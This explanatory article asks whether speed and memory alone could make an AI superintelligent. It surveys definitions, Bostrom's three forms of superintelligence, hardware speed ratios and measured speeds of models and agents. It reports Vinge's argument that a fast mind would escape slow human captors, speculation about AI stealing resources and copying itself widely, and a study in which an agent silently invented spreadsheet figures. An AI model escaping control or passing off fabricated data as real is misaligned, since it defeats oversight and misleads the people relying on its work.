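# Superintelligence from speed and memory alone, and whether human level is a meaningful threshold

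## What do AGI, superintelligence and human level mean?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or superintelligence) is hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all cognitive domains. One way to reach it would be to build a machine that thinks better than any person. Another might be to build one that thinks about as well as a competent person, but much faster and with a memory that does not fade.

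Suppose an assistant of that second sort has no better judgement about any single page than a good analyst. At one o'clock someone gives it a month's reading of company filings, research papers and interview transcripts, and by five it has read all of it and remembers everything. An analyst who reads eight hours a day for twenty working days would take 160 hours, so the assistant is forty times as fast. Do its speed and memory make it superintelligent?

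The case raises two questions. Can speed and memory alone make a system more capable than people, or does that take better thinking at each step? And is "human level", the point where a machine matches people, worth watching for? Researchers and companies use the main terms in these questions in several senses, so the definitions come first.

### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which people and which tasks.

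*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the AI developer Google DeepMind, traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could be used in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the framework, independently coined the term in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book.

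Two leading developers now define AGI differently. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, which evaluates AI systems, dates that wording to 2018 in an overview of definitions. At Google DeepMind, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) describe AGI in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks".

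To pass OpenAI's test, a system has to do work that somebody would pay for, with a high degree of autonomy and better than people do it. The wording doesn't exclude physical work. Google DeepMind's test covers mental tasks whether or not anyone would pay for them, such as following a story or recognising that a friend is upset, and the system only has to match people. A system could in principle pass either test and fail the other.

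Definitions also differ on whether they include speed. Gubrud's does. Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list of ten cognitive faculties because a system's speed depends partly on how it thinks and partly on its hardware and network connection. They still want evaluators to measure it, because a system that fixes a coding bug in one minute is likely to be far more useful than one that needs six hours. Under their scheme, evaluators would report the assistant's forty-fold speed separately from its cognitive scores.

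### Superintelligence and its forms

The idea of a machine far beyond people is older than the term AGI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions most later writers use, credits Good in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) as perhaps the first to set out the essentials of the scenario. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every field, from creative scientific work to wisdom and dealing with people. The 2014 book defines it as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This wording is now in general use, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote it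 in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*.

The older definition compares the machine's intelligence with that of the best people, while the newer one compares performance, which speed can raise. Neither definition quantifies "much" or "greatly".

Bostrom's book then separates three forms that a superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence can do all that a human mind can do, but much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain, running on fast hardware. In a passage that Milan (2024) reprints in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom says that an emulation running ten thousand times as fast as the biological original could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it could do about a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day, since eight hours multiplied by a million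 is a little over nine hundred years. The analyst's assistant, at forty times human speed, is a modest example of the same form.

A collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects. The entry *Collective superintelligence* on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, adds that the whole must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Designers can improve such a system by adding members or organising them better. Corporations are the closest familiar example, as AISafety.info notes in *Are corporations superintelligent?*, but Bostrom reserves the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any present human group. In the 1998 paper he had already excluded companies and the scientific community. He wrote that they can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time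 conversation with "the scientific community".

A quality superintelligence thinks better, not only faster. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, it can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, but it need not be quicker or better at the tasks people already manage. The chapter compares this to the gap between people and other animals. An ape could not follow a legal contract however much time it had. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* adds that the system must be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

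Bostrom also distinguishes between the "direct reach" and "indirect reach" of the three forms. Their direct reach differs because they suit different tasks. But any of them could eventually build the others, so he treats their indirect reach as the same.

Two decades before Bostrom's book, the science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge made a similar distinction. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that people could not keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned at home by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute on the masters' clock. He thought the prisoner would surely find a way out within some years of the prisoner's own time. Vinge called this fast thinking "weak superhumanity", and it corresponds to Bostrom's speed superintelligence.

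Vinge used the term "strong superhumanity" for a mind that surpasses the human mind in more than its speed, an idea close to quality superintelligence. He found it hard to say what such a mind would be like, and only contrasted it with a dog's mind running at very high speed. An example in the same spirit would be a mind that is to people as people are to dogs.

### Tokens, training and two kinds of speed

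Most of today's general-purpose AI systems are built around a language model, and "fast" has two meanings for such a system. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes by taking in all the text so far and computing a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end, and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete. Burnell and colleagues say that converting text into tokens loses some information, and they point to models' difficulty with spelling.

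To train a model, a developer runs enormous quantities of text through a network and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. In further rounds of training, the developer rewards good answers. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce answers, usually with the weights fixed. Inference compute is the computation used during inference, and it grows with the amount of text the model writes, including any reasoning before its final answer.

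A model generates an answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Serial speed is how fast a single copy of the model produces this sequence. An operator can also run many copies at the same time, and throughput is the total work they complete per hour. Doubling the number of copies doubles throughput, as long as each copy has separate work to do, but does not change serial speed.

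*Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching at once would be only slightly faster than one. Other tasks can be divided almost perfectly. Bostrom's 1998 paper mentions a project to recruit a hundred thousand volunteers to lend their home computers over the internet, and he judged the method best suited to work such as breaking a code by trying every possible key. The computers in such a search can work independently until one of them finds the key.

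The guide lists the disadvantages of a group compared with a single fast mind. The group has to split the task into pieces, its members spend effort communicating, and it cannot complete any single piece as quickly as the fast mind could.

One assistant that reads forty times as fast as the analyst could finish the month of reading in an afternoon. So could forty assistants that read at the analyst's pace, each with a fortieth of the pile. But none of the forty would have read everything, so they might all miss a contradiction between a filing in one share and a transcript in another unless they compared notes.

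### Four kinds of memory

The claim that the assistant "loses none of it" is just as ambiguous. It could refer to any of four abilities, and a system can be strong in one and weak in another.

Burnell and colleagues define attention capacity as the amount of information a system can focus on at once. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is the context window, the amount of text it can take into account at one time. An assistant whose window holds a month of documents can compare a figure on the first page with one on the last without rereading. If the window holds only a tenth of them, the assistant must work from summaries or reread the documents.

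Psychologists use the term semantic memory for stored knowledge of facts that are not tied to a particular occasion, such as the boiling point of water or the rules of contract law. A person builds up this knowledge over decades, while a language model acquires most of its knowledge in training. The model's knowledge is stored in its weights, so it is available even when the context window is empty.

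Burnell and colleagues judge a memory by how much it holds, how long it holds it and how accurate it is. A memory can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. For example, an assistant might retain something from each of a thousand reports but attribute one company's profit to another.

In the analyst's case, learning from experience is the easiest ability to overlook. After a month of reading, a human analyst knows more facts and has usually also become somewhat better at analysis. Lasting improvement of this kind after training has ended is called continual learning. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from the text in front of them. Such a system loses what it picked up from that text once the text is gone, unless the harness saves notes and supplies them again later. The harness is the software around a model that gives it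 tools, manages its memory and runs it through a task. An assistant could keep every page word for word and still approach the next month's reading in exactly the same way.

Burnell and colleagues give a way to tell a failure of learning from a failure of memory. A system's learning has failed if it recalls its old facts correctly but cannot take in a correction to them, whereas its memory has failed if it takes in the correction but has lost it a week later.

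### Human level

A machine reaches human level, or parity, when its ability equals that of a stated group of people on a stated set of tasks. Writers often omit the group, the tasks or both. The analyst's assistant is at human level if the group is good analysts and the task is judging a document. The example doesn't specify how it compares with a typical adult at calming a frightened child or planning a wedding.

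The standard for human level depends heavily on which people a machine is compared with. In surveys that Bostrom reports in his 2014 book, experts estimated when a machine would carry out most human professions at least as well as "a typical human". *A Definition of AGI*, a framework that draws on psychological tests, sets the standard at "a well-educated adult". Burnell and colleagues would use a demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. They call the sample's measured performance the human baseline, and evaluators compare a machine's score with it. Good's standard of "any man however clever" is far higher, since it includes the best living specialist in every subject.

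Bostrom places human level on a longer scale of capability. In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, a machine first reaches rough parity with the human baseline, then equals the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and, if its capability keeps growing, attains what he calls "strong superintelligence", vastly beyond that combined total. Unlike Vinge's similar term "strong superhumanity", which refers to a different kind of mind, Bostrom's term refers to how much capability a system has. Bostrom did not expect AI to stay at the human baseline for long, and compared its progress to a train that is "likely to swoosh right by" Humanville Station.

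## How does the argument from speed and memory run?

Bostrom expected AI to pass human level quickly partly because the brain's limits on speed and memory are biological, and a machine that thought like a person would not share them. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine can match a human mind step for step. Given the same information, its next inference or judgement is as good as a competent person's.
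2. Digital hardware can run those steps faster than a brain can, and can store more.
3. More speed and more memory produce better performance across most tasks.
4. So the machine surpasses people, with no better method of thinking.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it doesn't establish superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. A machine that surpassed people at most tasks but only equalled them at negotiation would satisfy line 4 without meeting his definition.

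The first premise depends on how much a model has to read, and how many attempts it makes, before it equals a person. The second can be checked against the measured speeds of working systems and tests of what they retain. The third depends on the results of experiments that give one model more time on the same problem, on whether a mediocre thinker with unlimited time could ever catch up with a better one, and on how much work has to wait for the outside world.

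### From Good to Sotala

Good (1962) guessed that ultraintelligent machines would arrive in 1978 and estimated their cost from the ten billion neurons of the human cerebral cortex. He added that this estimate might be too high, because future electronic components would run "some million times as fast as a neuron". He seems to have treated speed as a way to lower the cost, since a component that fast could do the work of many neurons in turn and the builders would need fewer components.

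Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both. In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, he again expected computers to gain a millionfold advantage in pulse rate, but thought the machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts working at once. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he expected the machine to surpass people at it and design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

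In the 1998 paper, Bostrom supposed that human-level AI existed and that nobody improved its software any further. Processor speed was then doubling about every eighteen months, so the same program would run twice as fast on the next generation of hardware. After a few more doublings, speed alone would make it a "weak superintelligence", which he called speed superintelligence in his later book. At that rate, a machine that started at the analyst's pace would reach the assistant's forty-fold speed in about eight years. In a 2005 postscript, he applied the idea to an upload (a whole brain emulation).

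Processors did not keep delivering speed in that form. Bostrom noted in a postscript of 2000 that IBM's planned Blue Gene computer would get its power from massive parallelism and not from dramatically faster chips. By the time of Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, most new computing power was coming from parallel hardware, and Kaj Sotala asked how much faster it could make a mind. He used Amdahl's law, a formula for the gain from sharing a program among several processors. If a fraction *f* of the work can be shared, then *n* processors speed the program up by a factor of

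1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

If nine-tenths of a program's work can be divided among processors, a thousand processors make the program 9.9 times as fast. A million make it only just under 10 times as fast, because the last tenth still takes as long as before.

Sotala thought that extra processors might still help a mind follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations before deciding, much as if it had a larger working memory. He also pointed out that a small advantage in serial speed accumulates. A mind that runs 10% faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than a month of extra thinking each year.

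Fast minds might also be able to make themselves faster. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished Good's intelligence explosion from what he called a "speed explosion". As Sotala describes it, fast digital researchers develop faster computers, move onto them and develop the next generation sooner. Suppose the first generation takes them eighteen months and each new one doubles their speed. The following generations take nine months, four and a half months and so on, and the endless series adds up to three years. In practice, Sotala wrote, the process would continue only until it met some bottleneck, such as the time needed to build the computers.

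A speed explosion produces faster minds of the same kind. Chalmers thought that producing better minds would require an "extendible method", a way of making intelligent systems that can itself be improved to make more intelligent ones. According to The New Atlantis's report on one of his talks, he did not count brain emulation as such a method. Bostrom was more hopeful in his 2005 postscript, because he thought it might be possible to enhance an upload's architecture once the upload existed.

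### Bostrom's ten advantages

In his 2014 book, Bostrom extended the comparison to ten advantages that digital minds could have over brains, five in hardware and five in software. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list. The right-hand column below classifies each advantage by what it would contribute.

| Advantage | Bostrom's reasoning | Contribution |
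|---|---|---|
| Speed of computational elements | Neurons peak at about 200 Hz, while processors run at about 2 GHz | Speed |
| Internal communication speed | Nerve signals travel at 120 m/s or less, optical signals at the speed of light | Speed or size |
| Number of elements | Skull and metabolism limit a brain, while a computer can fill a warehouse | Size |
| Storage capacity | Human working memory holds four or five chunks of information | Memory |
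| Reliability, lifespan, sensors | Brains tire after a few hours and decay after a few decades | Endurance |
| Editability | Experiments are easier on software than on living tissue | Better methods |
| Duplicability | Software can quickly fill the available hardware with exact copies | Copies |
| Goal coordination | Identical programs can share one goal | Copies |
| Memory sharing | Each copy can receive what the others have learned | Copies and memory |
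| New modules and algorithms | A machine could have dedicated machinery for engineering, as people have for vision | Better methods |

Much of this list lies outside the argument from speed and memory alone. Editability and new modules would improve the way the machine thinks, and the argument assumes no such improvement. Duplicability, coordination and memory sharing would turn one mind into a group, and Bostrom calls a powerful enough group a collective superintelligence. Memory sharing also requires the copies to store knowledge in a common format, and he did not expect the first emulations to have one.

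A machine that read at the analyst's pace but never stopped would get through more than four times as much as she does, because it would work 168 hours a week to her 40.

In a 2009 essay, Bostrom wrote that better architectures and learning algorithms, though harder to predict, might matter more than speed and memory. An example that Sotala cites from a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology supports this view. Between 1988 and 2003, performance on a benchmark problem in production planning improved by a factor of about 43 million. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000, though one planning problem can't represent thinking in general.

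### What the hardware ratios measure

The most quoted numbers in the debate come from the first two rows of the table. Dividing two billion cycles a second by 200 gives ten million, and dividing the speed of light, about 300 million metres a second, by 120 gives 2.5 million, but neither result is a ratio of thinking speeds.

A neuron is slow, but a brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion of them working at the same time. A single processor that simulated one neuron per clock cycle, at two billion cycles a second, would need 50 seconds to update 100 billion neurons once. In that time, a neuron firing at its peak rate would fire 10,000 times. On these very simple assumptions, the processor would run the brain 10,000 times slower than real time, even though its clock is ten million times faster than a neuron's peak firing rate. Keeping pace with the brain would take 10,000 such processors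 working together without delay.

This is why Good expected an ultraparallel machine. Bostrom also argued that, because the brain's parts are slow, anything a person does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred steps in sequence, so the brain has to do many things at once. It copes badly with calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. A machine that combined the brain's parallel pattern-matching with fast sequential processing could do many tasks far more efficiently. A pocket calculator already shows the advantage for arithmetic, but it doesn't show how much of ordinary judgement consists of long sequences.

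Nobody knows how many machine operations a human thought takes. Estimates that Sotala collected for a human-level mind run from 10¹¹ arithmetic operations a second, for a program free to use any method that works, to 10²⁵, a hundred trillion times as many, for a detailed emulation. A computer that ran the program at a thousand times human speed could run the emulation far slower than a human thinks.

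Signal speed mostly limits how large a mind can be. Bostrom considers a system in which any two parts must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within ten milliseconds. A nerve impulse travels 1.2 metres in that time, so the parts of a biological brain can be at most 60 centimetres apart. An electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet under the same limit. At that size, however, a signal and reply between its most distant parts would take as long as in the largest possible biological brain. A designer can use the 2.5-million-fold advantage in signal speed to make a system larger or to shorten its delays, but using all of it for size leaves no gain in speed.

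One useful step in a language model can take many clock cycles. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the delays in the A100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2020. Its clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. A language model mainly multiplies large grids of numbers, and an efficient multiplication on this chip takes at least 100 microseconds. A typical large model has about a hundred layers with at least two multiplications each, and all of them must run one after another. Two hundred multiplications take at least 20 milliseconds, so a single copy writes at most 50 tokens a second.

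In those 20 milliseconds the clock ticks about 28 million times, and a neuron at 200 Hz could fire four times. The chip can work on many requests at once, so its throughput is much higher than its serial speed. The figure of 50 tokens applies to one generation of hardware, and faster chips or smaller models would change it. Even so, counting clock ticks greatly overstates the model's speed.

### A thousand switches for every spike

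*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a more careful version of the comparison. It starts from the fact that transistors switch billions of times a second while neurons fire at most about a hundred times, which makes transistors at least ten million times as fast. To allow for the complexity of a neuron, it supposes that hundreds of transistors represent each neuron's state and have to switch 1,000 times in series for every spike, the pulse that a neuron sends when it fires. Dividing ten million by 1,000 still leaves a machine that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person.

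The margin for error is wide. The machine's speed advantage would still be forty-fold if each spike took 250,000 switches in series, and it would disappear only at ten million. The brain's parallel design also helps the machine, because parallel hardware could do the brain's simultaneous work all at once.

However, the calculation covers only the information that a spike carries, not the work of determining whether the neuron should fire. The supplement acknowledges that scientists have no consensus on how many transistors that work would take, but offers the opinion that it is unlikely to need well over a thousand switches in series. If the neuron simply adds its inputs, it would not need that many. Bostrom's 1998 paper gives each neuron about 5,000 synapses, the junctions where it receives signals, and a circuit that adds numbers in pairs can total 5,000 numbers in thirteen rounds. If a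 neuron does something more complicated than adding, the sequence could be longer.

A more serious difficulty is the assumption that engineers can build as much of the circuitry as possible into the hardware. According to the supplement itself, a simpler model of the brain with hard-wired rules could not learn. A mind that learns has to store its connection strengths where it can change them, and looking them up may take time. On the A100, fetching a number from the nearest cache, a small store of fast memory, takes about 30 clock cycles, and fetching one from the next cache takes 200 to 350. If each of the thousand steps had to wait for a fetch, the advantage would drop from 10,000 to about 330 with the nearer cache and to 30 to 50 with the farther one. This case, which is close to the speed of the analyst's assistant, is pessimistic because designers could avoid some of these delays by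 placing memory beside each circuit.

The machine would also be enormous. It would need hundreds of transistors for each of nearly 100 billion neurons, or tens of trillions in total, plus circuits for some 500 trillion synapses. The distance signals must travel need not rule it out by itself. At 10,000 times human speed, the interval between spikes shrinks from ten milliseconds to one microsecond, but light still travels 300 metres in that time.

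Two commenters on the LessWrong post argued over whether such a machine is practical. One, an engineer who works on AI chips, proposed a separate multiplying circuit for every connection in a network, and estimated that the network could run one to two million times as fast as a brain. For a model with 175 billion connections, this would take about 310,000 times the silicon in one of Nvidia's H100 chips. The other commenter replied that a single chip with a million billion circuits, enough for a much larger network, would cover about two square kilometres. The time signals take to cross it would limit its clock to roughly 300,000 ticks a second, only about 300 times the brain's rate on the engineer's figures. The engineer answered that designers would use thousands of small chips with separate clocks, but signals would still take time to travel between them.

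The supplement's comparison is persuasive as a point about what physics permits. Even if its assumptions were wrong by a factor of a hundred, a machine would still be a hundred times as fast as a person. But the calculation assumes that engineers already know which computations amount to human thought, and it doesn't estimate the speed of any existing machine.

### Bengio's second hypothesis

The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio restated the argument in 2023 in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, with less emphasis on speed. He begins with the hypothesis that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine because brains are biological machines. To reject this, he writes, one would have to believe either that intelligence has a supernatural ingredient or that it depends on the material that carries out the computation. This supports the first premise in principle, but doesn't indicate when such a machine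 might be built.

His second hypothesis is that a computer able to learn as well as a person would usually end up more intelligent than people, because the technology gives it further advantages. He describes two main ones. An AI system can copy itself onto as many computers as it has access to, and the copies can pool what each learns. It can also take in far more information than a person. A brain has a huge capacity, but a person's eyes and ears take in information slowly, whereas AI systems can already read the whole internet fairly quickly.

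Copying and bandwidth therefore matter at least as much to Bengio's argument as speed does. This makes the argument more robust, because it could succeed even if each copy thought no faster than a person. It also proves something different, since a million copies that pool their experience might outperform every human being through their number, even if the analyst's single assistant could not.

The starting point is different too. Bengio assumes that machines can learn as well as people, but he acknowledges that people may still have an advantage. Evolution gave brains inductive biases, built-in tendencies that help a learner draw the right lesson from limited evidence, and current AI systems lack some of them. If a machine needs a thousand examples where a child needs one, reading a thousand times faster only lets it keep up with the child.

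### Has the machine already spent its advantage?

The same difficulty came up in a 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book, during discussion of the chapter on how long the step from human level to superintelligence would take. *Superintelligence 6* summarises Bostrom as arguing for a quick transition partly because a smart machine could read the entire internet fast and become much better as a result. One participant asked why a machine that could read that fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. The same objection applied to hardware, since if more computers could make up for weaker software, the developers would surely have bought more before reaching human level.

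Other participants looked for a way around this. One suggested that machines below human level may be unable to use text at all, so the whole library would become available to them at once when they reached that level, but admitted that somebody would then have to explain the sudden jump. Another suggestion was that a human-level machine could earn or steal resources that its developers lacked. That might apply to a few people in a basement, but hardly to a government-funded project.

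The history of language models supports the objection. A model does its reading during training, before it reaches any parity with people, and Bengio himself attributes some of the surprising abilities of language models to how much they have read. Their current performance therefore already includes the gain from that reading, so the gain can't be added again.

Whether this defeats the first premise depends on what parity means, as two versions of the analyst's assistant show. One judges each document as well as a good analyst does, and makes forty judgements in the time she takes to make one. The other has poorer judgement, but in a month it can read every document forty times, write forty drafts and choose the best, so its report is as good as hers. The first assistant has parity per step, so it would still equal the analyst if it were slowed to her pace. The second has only parity of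 output, which it would lose at that pace.

The argument needs parity per step, because only then does the machine still have unused speed to take it further when it reaches human level. A machine with parity of output may have already used all its speed to get there. Another member of the reading group made nearly this point in defence of Bostrom. They argued that a machine that reached human level purely by thinking better would be superintelligent immediately, because its speed and memory would give it a further advantage. A machine that had relied on its other resources would still have to improve its thinking.

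Chess gives a real example of output parity. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue played about as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it needed a supercomputer to do so. As a commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* recalls, programs on ordinary computers could match the best players only with orders of magnitude more time to think. These programs made up for weaker judgement of each position by examining vastly more positions, so they were already using their speed when they reached human level. Faster hardware and better software have since made engines far stronger than any human player.

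A machine that matches human output can still surpass people later, but the argument then depends on additional speed, which somebody has to build or buy. This is close to Bostrom's 1998 version, in which human-level AI becomes superintelligent over several hardware generations.

A whole brain emulation would avoid the objection almost entirely. It would copy a person's way of thinking directly, so it would match that person step for step while running at the same speed and having read no more. All the extra speed would still be available. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and existing systems reached their present abilities by reading more than anyone could in a lifetime.

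A trained model can still gain from reading quickly. The filings and interview transcripts on the analyst's desk may be new or private, in which case no model has read them in training, and an assistant that reads them in an afternoon learns things its training did not cover. How much this helps depends on how well the assistant judges each page.

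## How much faster than people are today's systems?

The analyst's assistant is assumed to be forty times as fast as a person, but measured speeds vary widely with the task. A leading language model writes about 16 times as fast as people talk. An agent (a model that uses tools to work through a job in many steps) often finishes an office task around ten times as fast as a professional. Most agents in published tests have been slower than people at clicking through ordinary software.

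### How fast people read, speak and type

People talk at about 150 words a minute. Most adults read silently at 200 to 300, and an ordinary typist manages 40 or 50.

According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed typing, movement, perception and memory in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* and found that in all of them, people process the information that changes the outcome of a task at roughly 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. English text carries about one bit per character, because readers can guess much of each word from what came before. A very good typist types 120 words a minute, which is about ten characters, or 10 bits, a second.

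The main objection to the figure is that it measures only how quickly people produce results. It greatly understates how much their brains process. A typist's brain constantly adjusts her fingers, posture and gaze, but none of this counts unless it changes the text. A chess move also counts as the same few bits whether the player thought for a second or an hour.

### How fast models write

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens a second soon after its release in September 2026. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so this is about 40 words a second, or 16 times the speed of speech. That is about 200 bits a second by Zheng and Meister's method. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 78.1 tokens a second for the Chinese developer DeepSeek's flagship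 model. At 100 tokens a second, a model would write 75 words a second, or 4,500 a minute, which is 30 times the speed of speech.

These rates apply only while the model is writing, and users never see much of what it writes. Before answering, a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, which most products hide or summarise. GPT-6 Astra has five effort settings that affect how much of this it does. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives its scores and delays at each setting. (OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.)

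| Effort setting | Score on the company's Intelligence Index | Minutes per index task | Seconds before the answer begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 3 |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 6 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 37 |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 | 97 |
| Maximum | 57 | 19.2 | 200 |

At 54 tokens a second, the model writes a 300-word answer in seven or eight seconds. At the maximum setting, the user first waits 200 seconds, so the average is 87 words a minute, which is slower than speech. At the low setting, the average is about 1,700 words a minute. The comparison with speech favors the person, because it leaves out the time a person would need to think before speaking.

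Models differ in how many tokens they need for the same result. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the same index score at their highest settings, but Astra used 27,000 tokens per task and Fable used 78,000. If both generated 54 tokens a second, Astra would take a little over eight minutes per task and Fable would take 24.

Tool calls add delays. When a model asks for a web search or runs a program, it stops writing until the harness returns the result, and if the step fails, the model may have to try again. On a set of professional tasks, Astra took an average of 24 turns and Fable took 60. Astra took fewer turns than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which took 45, but Astra's rating on these tasks was about 45 points lower.

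Today's systems usually read faster than they write. All the input is available at the start, so the chips can process many of its tokens together, but each output token can only be produced after the one before it. If the analyst reads 250 words a minute, an assistant would have to read about 10,000 a minute to get through a month of her reading in four hours. Long documents still cause a delay. In *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling*, the research organisation Epoch AI timed the wait for the first token with reasoning switched off. The wait grew almost in proportion to the length of the text for two Claude models, but for two GPT-5.6 models each additional block of text added more delay than the last.

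### Agents and professionals on the same tasks

The best-known comparison of models and professionals on whole pieces of work is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from 44 occupations. Each task had a written request, often with reference files, and called for work such as a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a set of slides. Other professionals then compared the model's work with the expert's without being told which was which.

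The experts reported taking an average of 404 minutes on each of the 220 public tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, so it was 90 times as fast. It also cost less than a dollar per task, compared with $361 for the expert's time. But graders preferred its work to the expert's only 39% of the time.

Somebody also has to check the model's work, which took a professional 109 minutes on average. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore estimated the time for a procedure in which an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task herself if it isn't good enough:

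expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time

For GPT-5 this is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The expert saves 44 minutes, making her 1.12 times as fast as she would be alone. Of three older models, the quickest was the least useful by the same calculation.

| Model | Share of tasks it won | Speed relative to the expert, model's time only | Speed with review and repair |
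|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

If GPT-5 answered instantly, the last figure would rise only from 1.12 to 1.14. If it kept its present speed but won 80% of the time, the figure would rise to about 2.1.

The formula is too harsh on GPT-5 because it assumes the expert redoes every task on which her own work was better, although graders most often described GPT-5's losing work as acceptable but weaker. It also allows no time for checking the expert's work. On the other hand, it leaves out the consequences of serious errors, and graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work as catastrophic. The expert times are self-reported, though other professionals checked them.

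For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired three freelancers for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They logged the freelancers' keystrokes, mouse movements and screens instead of asking them how long they took. Four agent systems attempted the same tasks. Where both the agent and the freelancers succeeded, the agent took 88.3% less time, making it about eight and a half times as fast. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the two agents whose costs the researchers could calculate averaged $0.94 and $2.39.

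The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. One agent could not extract the figures from images of bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it.

The recordings also show that the agents worked differently from people. The freelancers mostly used menus and windows, while the agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including visual design. On the tasks that both completed, the agents took 96.4% fewer actions. Each agent action therefore took about three times as long as a human one, although the logs split human actions more finely. Much of the agents' speed advantage came from this difference in method, which the argument from speed and memory doesn't assume.

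A 2026 study returned to the GDPval tasks with a newer model. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, ran GLM 5.2, a model with publicly available weights, as an agent on all 220. It took 22.7 minutes and cost $1.92 per task on average, after weighting for the size of each occupation and sector. On tasks where its work at least equalled the expert's, its lead depended on the field:

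- In legal work, the expert took 1.31 hours and the agent 0.38, so the agent was 3.4 times as fast.
- In business and finance, the times were 3.34 and 0.39 hours, a lead of 8.6 times.
- In the work of factory supervisors, they were 9.04 and 0.64 hours, a lead of 14 times.

The business and finance result is closest to the analyst's case, but it is well below forty-fold. GLM 5.2's lead is smaller than GPT-5's partly because it took about five times as long on each task.

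Zeinali and colleagues also compared the agent with experts who used AI. These experts took about 23% less time than experts working alone, and GLM 5.2 matched their work only about half as often as it matched the work of experts without AI. When it did match the experts who used AI, it took about 84% less time than they did. A language model judged the quality and agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 sample comparisons, so these success rates are rough.

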